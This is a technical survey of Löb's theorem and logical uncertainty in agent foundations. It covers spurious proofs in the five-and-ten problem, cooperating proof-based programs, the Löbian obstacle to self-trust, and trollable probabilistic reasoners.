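Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let $P$ be a contradiction, such as $0 = 1$. Then $\Box P \to P$ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves that $0 = 1$.

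For an agent that acts on proofs, the theorem works like a self-fulfilling prophecy. The agent's program can make a sentence true once the agent proves it. If the proof system can prove this fact about the program, then by the theorem it can also prove the sentence.

### How an agent proves that it should take the five

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how this affects an agent. The agent $A$ and its universe $U$ are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's code.

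```
Agent A
1  Search, up to a fixed limit, for a proof of a sentence of the form
   "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",
   where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
2  If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the five.
3  Otherwise, take the ten.
```

Universe U
4  If A = 10, pay 10.
5  If A = 5, pay 5.
```

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. This is surprising because the payoff in lines 4 and 5 is 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, so there seems to be no way to prove a sentence in which $x$ is greater than $y$. Let $S$ be the sentence "if $A = 5$ then $U = 5$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$".

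1. Suppose that $S$ has a proof and that line 1 finds it.
2. In $S$, $x$ is 5 and $y$ is 0, so line 2 takes the five.
3. Line 5 then pays 5, which makes the first half of $S$ true.
4. The agent has not taken the ten, so the second half of $S$ has a false premise. In ordinary logic, that makes it true as well.
5. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true. The proof system can establish this itself, because the argument uses nothing but the two programs.
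6. By Löb's theorem, $S$ is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but the search in line 1 stops at a limit. Critch's version of the theorem applies to limited searches when the limit is high enough.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The system has not proved anything false. Since the agent doesn't take the ten, "if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$" and "if $A = 10$ then $U = 10$" are both true and provable. The mistake is in line 2, where the agent uses such an implication to predict the utility of taking the ten.

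Searching longer can't correct the error, because a long search causes it. An agent that stopped searching early would find no proof and take the ten.

The program treats the two actions differently, since it takes the five if it finds a certain proof and takes the ten by default. An agent that treated them equally would search for any proof of what both actions are worth, starting with the shortest, and take the action that the first such proof shows to be better. In this universe it would find the genuine proof first and take the ten. But if line 4 ran a long calculation before paying the 10 dollars, a genuine proof would have to follow the calculation to its end, while a spurious one could skip it by showing that the agent never gets to line 4. Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs hardly get longer as the universe becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated universe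 the shortest proof is a spurious one.

Uncertainty about its hardware doesn't help a proof-based agent, just as it didn't help Emmy. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem and that everything works. In the other 5 percent of cases, it correctly values the ten at 10 and the five at 5. If it finds a spurious proof that taking the ten yields 0 in the main case, it values the ten at $0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ on average and the five at 5. It therefore takes the five, which makes the spurious sentence true in the main case, just as before.

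### Doing what it proves it will not do

The spurious proof works only because the agent can prove that it won't take the ten. One repair is to have the agent search, before line 1, for a proof that it won't take the five or a proof that it won't take the ten. If it finds one, it immediately takes the action that the proof excludes, which makes the proof's conclusion false. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a similar rule for agents that use probabilities. If such an agent is too sure of which action it will take, it takes a different one.

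Suppose the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The new search then never finds a proof, because a proof that the agent won't take the ten would make it take the ten, and the system would have proved a falsehood. This also rules out the spurious proof. $S$ implies that taking the ten pays 0, and line 4 implies that it pays 10, so a proof of $S$ could be extended to a proof that the agent doesn't take the ten. The new search would find this extended proof, provided it covers slightly longer proofs than line 1 does. Since the new search finds nothing, line 1 can't find a proof of $S$ either, and the agent takes the ten.

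The repair takes more computing time. The new search has to cover any proof that combines a proof from line 1's range with a proof of what the ten really pays. If proofs use 50 different symbols, each extra symbol multiplies the number of strings to check by 50, so ten extra symbols multiply it by about $10^{17}$. If line 4 contains a long calculation, the extra length may be much greater.

The rule also prevents the agent from proving, within its search limit, what it is about to do. A short proof that it will take the ten would yield a short proof that it won't take the five, and the rule would then make it take the five. Anyone else who uses the same axioms and a similar limit cannot prove it either, but a reasoner with stronger axioms may be able to.

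The repair also works only if the axioms are sound. If a mistaken axiom let a self-driving car prove that it won't drive off a bridge, the rule would make it drive off the bridge. Agents that reason with probabilities face a similar difficulty in a problem called Troll Bridge.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

The agent took the five because its programmer had written it to respond to a proof that way. If the programmer chooses a desirable response instead, Löb's theorem can help the agent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the theorem to make programs cooperate in a single round of the game when each can read the other's source code.

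One program that could do this was already known. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. But if a comment is added to one of two CliqueBots, they defect against each other. Simulating the opponent instead is difficult, because two programs that start by simulating each other never finish.

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a PA proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome when two FairBots meet is harder to see, because each one's move seems to depend on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

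Vladimir Slepnev first proved that the FairBots cooperate. Suppose two programmers wrote them separately, perhaps in different languages. Let $A$ be "the first cooperates with the second" and $B$ be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. PA can read the two programs, so it proves $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$.
2. If "$A$ and $B$" is provable, then $A$ and $B$ are each provable.
3. In that case both programs find the proofs they are looking for, so $A$ and $B$ are both true. PA has now proved that if "$A$ and $B$" is provable, it is true.
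4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "$A$ and $B$". Both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

The programs don't even have to use the same axioms, as long as both sets can prove everything that some suitable common system proves.

Two FairBots don't defect against each other, though that may seem equally consistent, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, reverse the rule in a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CUPODs defect against each other if their search limit is high enough, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. It is provable that if there is a proof that they both defect, then they do. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that they both defect.

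*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a FairBot with a limited proof search meets a CUPOD with the same limit, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. In the paper's proof system, the same swap turns every proof into another valid proof of equal length, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

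### Making the programs more prudent

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus has "cooperated" by not mutating into a strain that would put its host in hospital, but nobody would reciprocate by going out and infecting friends.

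Their PrudentBot makes two checks before it cooperates. PA must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The second check needs this axiom even for an opponent as simple as FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot's search fails requires the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

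Barasz and colleagues consider programs that act only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour. If such a program looks only at how the opponent treats the program itself, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. To provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, such a program must therefore look at how the opponent treats a third party.

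An agent with the repair from the five-and-ten problem does badly against FairBot because the repair makes the agent unpredictable, which rules out cooperation by proof. If FairBot found a proof that the agent cooperates, the agent could find a slightly longer proof that it doesn't defect, and would then defect. If the axioms are sound, FairBot therefore finds no such proof and defects, at least if its search reaches no further than the agent's.

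Critch sees a challenge here to causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Neither output affects the other, so a causal theorist could argue that either FairBot would do better to print "defect". Critch replies that no program can defect while a FairBot cooperates with it. A program that would print "defect" has different code, and the FairBot in the other room would have responded to that code.

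This explains why a programmer should submit FairBot, but not how FairBot could choose for itself. FairBot never evaluates what would happen if it defected. It follows a rule that someone outside the game selected by comparing programs, much as Orseau and Ring's designer selects a program to install in the world. Cooperation by proof therefore doesn't require action counterfactuals, but it doesn't explain them either.

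Barasz and colleagues say their theorems do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. They note that the perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and that even limited versions of their programs might take intractably long to run.

### When the search has a limit

The original FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no physical agent can do. Critch's version, FairBot$_k$, considers only proofs of at most $k$ characters. To analyse it, he proves a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, and let $\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)$ mean that $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $f(k)$ characters. If $f$ grows fast enough, then

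$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k\; \bigl(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\bigr), \text{ then } \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\; p(k)$$

for some threshold $\hat{k}$. The proof follows the same steps as before, with a limit on the length of each intermediate proof. The argument itself is the same for every $k$, so only the numbers in it get longer, and they grow slowly. Writing down a $k$ of one million takes just 20 binary digits. For large $k$, there is room for the whole argument within the limit.

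Critch takes $p(k)$ to be "FairBot$_k$ cooperates with itself" and concludes that $p(k)$ holds for every sufficiently large $k$. He extends this result to pairs of different programs with different limits, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

Nobody knows how large $k$ has to be in practice, and Levine lists this as an open problem. For a specific proof system, someone would first have to show that proof lengths grow in the way Critch's theorem requires, and then calculate the threshold. Duclaux and colleagues fixed one proof system and used Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, to show that FairBot$_k$ cooperates with itself in that system too, once $k$ is large enough.

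Duclaux and colleagues also show that predicting a failed search can be much harder than predicting a successful one. The proof a search finds is enough to show that it succeeds, but showing that it fails requires ruling out every proof up to the length limit. Their example is AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most $k$ characters that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the search must fail, because finding a proof would make AntiBot cooperate and the proved statement false. AntiBot therefore defects, but the system can't prove this in $k$ characters or fewer, because the search would have found that proof. So predicting what a program does after a failed search sometimes takes a longer proof than the search could have found.

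Some matches between simple programs are undecided for this reason. One opponent defects if its code search identifies the other player as CUPOD, and cooperates with everyone else. It cooperates with FairBot$_k$, but only because its own search fails, and FairBot$_k$ may be unable to prove that within $k$ characters. The outcome is connected to the open question in logic of whether a system can prove, in about $n$ characters, that none of its proofs of up to $n$ characters ends in a contradiction. PrudentBot avoids a similar difficulty by using stronger axioms. A program with a limited search can only raise its limit, which may require more computation than a bounded agent has.

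### Trusting a successor

An agent that improves itself has to decide whether to trust its successor. It can't check everything a cleverer successor will do, because that would mean doing all of the successor's thinking itself, so it has to base its approval on how the successor makes decisions. Fallenstein and Soares call this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent being will do.

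Suppose an agent acts only when its axioms $T$ prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The natural argument for building it is that the successor will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, and whatever $T$ proves is true, so $b$ will be safe.

For the agent to use this argument, $T$ has to prove "if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe". By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves that $b$ is safe. Since the agent doesn't know which actions its successor will consider, it needs the argument for every $b$. $T$ would therefore prove that every action is safe, including driving off a bridge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. They wanted agents that "tile", which the LessWrong wiki entry *Tiling agents* describes as creating similar or slightly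 better versions of themselves that do the same in turn.

The obstacle is odd because the agent would accept any of the successor's proofs it could read, yet it can't prove that the ones it hasn't seen are equally reliable. An agent that will act tomorrow on proofs it hasn't found yet has the same problem with its own later self.

One way round the obstacle is to give the successor weaker axioms. The agent can use the systems that Barasz and colleagues use, in which PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Suppose "$b$ is safe" means that, in a computable world, $b$ never leads to a disaster. If this is false, a disaster happens at some step, and PA can prove that it happens by calculating that far. If PA also proved that $b$ is safe, it would be inconsistent. An agent with PA+1 knows that PA is consistent, so it can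 trust all of PA's proofs about safety. It can therefore approve a successor that uses PA, and an agent with PA+2 can likewise approve a successor that uses PA+1.

But the chain is finite. An agent that starts with PA+10 can approve a successor that uses PA+9, and so on for ten generations, until the last one uses PA and can't approve another agent like itself. Someone has to decide at the outset how many generations there will be. Each successor may be faster than its parent, but it can prove less. PrudentBot, for example, would not work with only PA, because its second check requires PA+1.

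### The procrastination paradox

The chain would never end if every agent in it could trust the next. But this kind of trust can leave a task undone forever. In the procrastination paradox, an agent that trusts whatever it will prove in the future has to press a button on some day, and it doesn't matter which. Each day, it presses the button unless it can prove that it will press it on a later day.

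1. On Monday, the agent thinks about Tuesday. It will either press the button then or wait, and it will wait only if it has a proof that it will press the button after Tuesday.
2. It trusts that proof. Whether it presses or waits on Tuesday, it concludes that it will press the button on some day after Monday.
3. This conclusion is itself a proof that it can leave the task for later, so it waits.
4. On Tuesday it reasons in the same way about Wednesday, and it goes on waiting every day after that.

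Each day the agent proves that it will eventually press the button, and it never does. Its trust on Monday depends on its trust on Tuesday, which depends on its trust on Wednesday, and so on, but no day's trust depends on anyone pressing the button. No observation can prove this claim false, because the agent might still press the button the next day. Observation could prove a claim of safety false, because the disaster it rules out would happen on a particular day.

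The descending chain avoids the paradox because it ends. If there are four agents, one for each day from Monday to Thursday, the last has no successor to leave the task to, so one of them presses the button by Thursday. The limit on the number of generations is a serious drawback, but it also prevents the agents from putting off the task forever.

### Changing the logic, or the standard of trust

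Another approach is to change the logic in which the agent reasons about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics* shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can form sentences about their own knowledge or beliefs. A common assumption about knowledge is that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows everything, including falsehoods. A weaker assumption about belief is that an agent never believes a contradiction. But if the agent believes this about itself, it follows from Löb's theorem that it believes a contradiction. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem and presents them as defensible models of human-like knowledge and belief. Any such logic has to give up either one of the facts behind Löb's theorem or part of the agent's trust in itself.

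Some recent work on self-improving AI gives up certainty instead. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) grants that a system can't fully certify its successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies systems that verify a change before adopting it, and compares the obstacles they face with the Löbian one. It also discusses Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design that rewrites its own code when its proof search finds a justification for the change. If the new code will also act on proofs from the same axioms, a justification that relies on those future proofs being correct faces the Löbian obstacle.

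Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Löb's theorem requires a proof that the successor's conclusions are true, and an agent that is 99 percent confident in them has no such proof. But this doesn't show that these agents will preserve their way of deciding, and Armstrong gave no positive result. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have seemed best before it observed anything.

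A set of research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes one of this approach's assumptions by letting the agent be slightly wrong about which future action will be best. The error does not grow as it carries over to the final result, so an error of 0.1 in the agent's estimate adds at most 0.1 to the apparent advantage of changing itself. This bound is not enough for tiling, because a small advantage that never disappears could still lead the agent to make the change. The error must also shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across the situations that self-modification could lead to. Whether a reasoner can learn to trust its later beliefs in this way depends on how it forms them. Logical inductors achieve a form of this trust without proving that their later beliefs are true.

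## Why can a Bayesian not simply assign probabilities to mathematical statements?

When an agent can neither prove nor disprove a statement, it seems natural to give it a probability, such as one in ten for each possible value of a distant digit of π. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that people do this even though the digit is not random. Mathematicians similarly estimate that a large number $N$ is prime with a probability of about $1/\ln N$, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near $10^{100}$. Someone who then notices that the number is odd should double this to 1 in 115, although she has learned nothing about the outside world.

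Standard probability theory doesn't allow a reasoner to assign a probability of one in ten to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an example from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). If the claim is true, a long enough calculation proves it, and a provable statement follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". When one statement implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7. If the claim is false, the same argument makes the reasoner certain that the digit is not a 7. One in ten is wrong in both cases, though nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low without doing the calculation.

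### What a coherent reasoner can be unsure about

Coherent probabilities obey three rules, in Yuan's version:

- A trivial logical truth has probability 1.
- Equivalent statements have equal probabilities.
- The probability of $X$ is the probability of "$X$ and $Y$" plus the probability of "$X$ and not $Y$".

If the reasoner accepts PA's axioms for arithmetic, every theorem of PA is equivalent to a trivial truth, so the first two rules give it probability 1.

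A theorem that Yuan attributes to the logician Haim Gaifman, who formalised coherence in 1964, describes the uncertainty that remains. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. Statements that PA can't settle, such as whether PA is consistent, are true in some models and false in others. According to the theorem, having coherent probabilities is equivalent to picking a model at random, where the probability of a statement is the chance that it is true in that model. But the 87,653rd digit of π is the same in every model. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure whether PA is consistent, but not about anything that a finite calculation would settle. This is the wrong kind of uncertainty for an embedded agent, which needs to be unsure about the output of its own program before it has finished running it.

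The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited time. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another, in which an implication constrains a reasoner's probabilities only after she has proved it. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, asked in the same year for a theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. He also thought that a reasoner who can't work out whether a statement is true should go by how often similar statements are true, which gives a probability of one in ten for the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rule about implications, as Hacking does, doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before the reasoner finds a proof.

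### Evidence that everyone already had

Logical omniscience also causes trouble in the philosophy of science. Astronomers had long known about a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Einstein's general theory of relativity did explain it, and physicists counted this strongly in the theory's favour. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule seems to forbid this. If the evidence $e$ is already certain, then $P(e)$ and $P(e \mid T)$ are both 1, so

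$$P(T \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(e)} = P(T),$$

and the evidence leaves the theory $T$ no more probable than before.

Daniel Garber named this the problem of old evidence in 1983. He suggested that a physicist becomes more confident in a theory by learning a logical fact, namely that the theory implies the evidence. A logically omniscient physicist could never learn this, because she would have known it as soon as she thought of the theory.

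In a comment on Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical example. A student has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50 percent sure that it is right. A friend tells her that if she sets the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but not that her formula agreed with it. A correct formula was bound to pass this test. If she had given a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong but passing anyway, her confidence should rise to

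$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 83 \text{ percent}.$$

The calculation makes sense only if she was unsure whether her formula would pass, which she could have worked out herself. It also doesn't explain where the 0.1 comes from. In 1990, the philosopher Ellery Eells found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's proposal.

### The bookie who has done the calculation

One of the main arguments for coherence, made by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that an agent with incoherent probabilities would accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. An agent that gives the digit a one-in-ten chance of being a 7 will pay or accept 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A bookie who has calculated the digit can buy the ticket if the digit is a 7, and gain 90 cents, or sell it if the digit is anything else, and gain 10 cents. The bookie takes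 no risk, because the digits of π could not have been different.

By de Finetti's standard, the agent has accepted a Dutch book. As Eells noted, the bookie needs only one logical fact that the agent doesn't know, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe. This standard seems too demanding. Someone who bets on a coin against a person who has already seen it land is less well informed but not irrational, and the agent that bets on the digit is in much the same position. The Dutch book argument treats the two cases differently because the coin could have landed the other way.

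Hacking and Eells called for a weaker requirement. Richard Pettigrew develops Hacking's idea in *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021), where the possibilities that matter are those the reasoner has not yet ruled out. A reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit still considers it possible that the digit is a 7 and possible that it isn't. The bookie's bet is then not a Dutch book, because she wins it in some of the possibilities she hasn't ruled out. When she proves something, she discards the possibilities that conflict with it. Pettigrew still requires logical omniscience, but only of ideal agents with unlimited computing power. Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring take a related approach in *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents*, which adds to the Bayesian framework an account of what an agent can infer with limited resources.

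*On Learning to Prove* (2019) describes a concrete set of possibilities that lets a reasoner give logically equivalent statements different probabilities and still update by Bayes' rule. But the memory required grows faster than exponentially with how deeply a statement nests phrases like "for every" and "there is", so no machine could use the method in its current form for complicated statements.

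These philosophers make a good case that someone can be unsure about mathematics without being irrational. It is a separate question whether a reasoner of this kind ends up with sensible beliefs, and that depends on its initial probabilities and on what it does with each new proof. (Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the betting requirement in a different way, by considering only bookies who can work out their bets efficiently.)

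### No program can be coherent about arithmetic

No agent can compute fully coherent probabilities for all statements of arithmetic. Suppose a program could compute, for every such statement, a probability that is coherent with PA. It would give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable statement probability 0. A sorter that outputs "yes" if a statement's probability is above one half and "no" otherwise would then output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable statement. But a variant of the liar program, $D$, makes the sorter fail. $D$ runs the sorter on the statement "$D$ outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the result is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The sorter always finishes, so $D$ does too, and PA can prove what $D$ outputs. The statement is therefore refutable if the sorter outputs "yes" and a theorem if it outputs "no", so the sorter is wrong either way.

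No such sorter can exist, so no program can calculate coherent probabilities for arithmetic. But a program can approach them by successive guesses. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) defines such probabilities using an endless process that draws sentences at random and rejects any that contradicts those already accepted. A sentence's probability is the chance that the process eventually accepts it. A contradiction can take arbitrarily long to find, so a program may have to revise its estimates many times, but they converge.

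Even these probabilities can be unreliable before there is a proof. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* considers a property that exactly 90 percent of the numbers up to $10^{100}$ have. Someone who knows this and picks out one of these numbers by a complicated formula should be 90 percent confident that it has the property, but Demski's method gives about 50 percent. Roughly, this is because the method is about as likely to draw "this number has the property" as its negation, and neither contradicts the known frequency.

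### Four requirements that conflict

Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no method of drawing sentences can meet even a short list of reasonable requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as a conflict between four conditions, simplified below.

1. A program can produce the probabilities by successive guesses that converge.
2. The final probabilities satisfy a weak form of coherence. For instance, if one statement becomes certain, so do its simple consequences.
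3. No statement ends up with probability 0 unless there is a disproof of it.
4. The reasoner generalises from examples. If a claim of the form "every number has this property" is true, and each case can be checked by calculation, its probability approaches 1.

According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), a reasoner that learns all true generalisations of the simple kind in the fourth condition, and is coherent in some plausible ways, must give arbitrarily low final probabilities to some short, true statements of a more complicated kind. The simple kind includes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The more complicated kind has the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$", as in the twin prime conjecture, which claims that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two.

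A sentence $Z$ about the reasoner's own probabilities illustrates the conflict. $Z$ reads, "For every positive fraction, the reasoner's probability for $Z$ is below that fraction on infinitely many days."

1. Suppose $Z$ is false. Then from some day on, the probability of $Z$ never falls below some positive fraction.
2. That is a true generalisation about days, and each day's guess can be checked. By the fourth condition, the reasoner becomes certain of it.
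3. The generalisation implies that $Z$ is false. By the second condition, the probability of $Z$ approaches 0, which contradicts step 1. So $Z$ is true.
4. Since $Z$ is true and the guesses converge, they must converge to 0. But if the axioms are sound, nobody can disprove a true statement, so the third condition fails.

The argument allows the reasoner any amount of time. The conflict arises because a program generates the reasoner's guesses, so a sentence of arithmetic can describe them.

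### What one can have without computation

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, show how much is possible if one gives up the first condition. They want a reasoner that can learn from examples, for instance by concluding that all ravens are black after seeing many black ones. But if the reasoner starts by treating each raven's colour as an independent coin flip, then even after a million black ravens it gives the next one only a one-half probability of being black. It also gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 0 and can never revise this.

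Their solution starts from the general claims instead of the individual ravens.

1. List every sentence that is true in at least one separating model. Roughly speaking, this is a model in which any exception to a general claim has a name in the language.
2. Choose one such model for each sentence.
3. Give the first model a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and in general the $i$th a weight of $1/(i(i+1))$. These weights add up to 1.
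4. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true.

"All ravens are black" then has some positive probability from the start, say 0.01. The probability that the first $n$ ravens are all black can only fall as $n$ grows, and it approaches 0.01, because any model with a non-black raven has a name for that raven and is eventually ruled out. When this probability has fallen to 0.02, the reasoner that has seen those $n$ black ravens is $0.01/0.02 = 50$ percent sure that all ravens are black, and when it has fallen to 0.0101, the reasoner is 99 percent sure. The requirement about names is essential because no observation could remove weight from models whose only non-black raven has no name.

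Hutter and colleagues admit that their agent is fictitious, because no program can decide in general which sentences have a separating model. They left approximating its probabilities as an open problem, but Sawin and Demski's theorem rules out even a program whose successive guesses converge to them. The agent is also logically omniscient. It gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows, so although it can learn about ravens, it can't be unsure about a digit of π.

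### Treating each theorem as evidence

One way to keep the probabilities computable is to start with an incoherent prior and correct it as the reasoner sees proofs. The prior follows the probability rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check, but it does not assign probability 1 to every theorem of PA. Whenever the reasoner sees a proof, it updates on the theorem by Bayes' rule, much as Pettigrew's reasoner discards possibilities.

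Let $A$ and $B$ be unproved statements that the reasoner treats as independent, each with probability 1/2. The four combinations of true and false then have probability 1/4 each. A proof that $A$ implies $B$ rules out the combination in which $A$ is true and $B$ is false. $A$ is true in only one of the remaining three, so its probability falls to 1/3. Now let $C$ be another independent statement with probability 1/2, and suppose the reasoner sees a proof of "$A$ or $C$". This rules out the cases in which both are false, which are half of the cases without $A$. The probability of $A$ becomes

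$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2/3} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

After learning two theorems, the reasoner assigns $A$ the same probability as it did at the start. This is harmless in itself, but more proofs can move the probability much further. Each proof that $A$ implies an independent statement with probability 1/2 halves the odds on $A$. Ten such proofs turn even odds into 1 to 1,024, and ten proofs like the one of "$A$ or $C$" restore even odds.

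In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that a "troll", someone who chooses which theorems to show the reasoner, never runs out of suitable ones. The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, requires the reasoner's probabilities to be computable and nonzero for every theorem.

1. Look at the probabilities that the reasoner gives to statements on the assumption that $A$ is true. If these were above one half for every theorem and at most one half for every refutable statement, they would provide the sorter that cannot exist.
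2. So some theorem $t$ has a probability of at most one half, given $A$. (If the sorter fails on a refutable statement instead, the negation of that statement is such a theorem.)
3. Every statement implies a theorem, so "$A$ implies $t$" is a theorem too. The troll proves it to the reasoner, and the odds on $A$ fall by at least half.
4. The reasoner's new probabilities are still computable, so the troll can find another theorem that does the same. To raise the odds on $A$, the troll does all this with "not $A$".

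The troll never says anything false, yet it can make the reasoner's confidence in $A$ swing between almost 0 and almost 1 forever if $A$ can be neither proved nor refuted. If $A$ has a proof, the troll can make the reasoner almost certain that $A$ is false before the proof is found.

It is often reasonable to become less confident in a statement because of what it implies. Demski mentions the Banach–Tarski paradox, a proof that one can divide a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and people who learn about the paradox may come to doubt the axiom. But the troll shows only the consequences that suit its purpose, and the reasoner updates as though nobody had selected them.

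Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the reasoner should allow for this selection, just as someone shown a few coloured balls should ask who chose them. Demski had no good way to model this. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, he sketches a result that rules out some solutions and suggests that trolling is fairly easy. He had also tried letting the reasoner update on the fact that a theorem is provable instead of on the theorem itself, but a troll can manipulate that reasoner too. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he calls the assumptions behind that approach highly questionable.

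Demski worries more about reasoners misleading themselves than about actual trolls. An agent that searches for proofs on its own still finds them in some order, and nothing guarantees that the order is fair. An embedded agent may also share its world with others who can choose what to prove to it.

### A prior that resists trolls

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's way of limiting the damage. Eisenstat's reasoner imagines that nature announces true sentences one at a time. Nature draws each sentence at random from a fixed distribution $\mu$ that gives every sentence a positive probability, and skips any that contradicts earlier announcements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. When the reasoner sees a proof of a theorem, it updates on nature having announced that sentence at that point, not just on the sentence being true.

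To see the difference, ignore all sentences except $A$, $B$ and their negations, and suppose nature is equally likely to draw any of the four. $A$ starts with a probability of 1/2. Nature then announces that $A$ implies $B$. In three cases out of four, the next draw determines whether $A$ is true, because drawing $A$ makes it true, while drawing "not $A$" or "not $B$" makes it false. If the next draw is $B$, then $A$ and "not $A$" remain equally likely. The probability of $A$ is therefore $1/4 + 1/4 \times 1/2 = 3/8$, slightly more than the 1/3 from the ordinary update.

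The difference becomes large when there are many proofs. No matter how many consequences of $A$ the troll has announced, the chance that nature draws $A$ next is still at least $\mu(A)$. So the reasoner's probability for $A$ can't fall below $\mu(A)$ before $A$ is refuted, and for the same reason it can't rise above $1 - \mu(\text{not } A)$ before $A$ is proved. The reasoner's beliefs also converge, and their limit depends on which sentences nature announces, not on the order. If nature eventually announces every theorem of PA, the limiting probabilities are coherent with PA.

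Those final probabilities meet the first three of the conditions that Sawin and Demski showed to be incompatible, so they can't meet the fourth. This reasoner will never become certain of some true generalisations about numbers, however many examples it sees.

The protection against trolls is also weaker than it looks. A commenter on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the probabilities in $\mu$ must add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 1 percent or more. The limits don't stop a troll from pushing the probability of any other sentence below 1 percent. Another commenter finds the method "a bit cheaty", since the reasoner resists the troll only by assuming that the next sentence will be drawn at random from $\mu$. It keeps assuming this even after a thousand one-sided announcements in a row.

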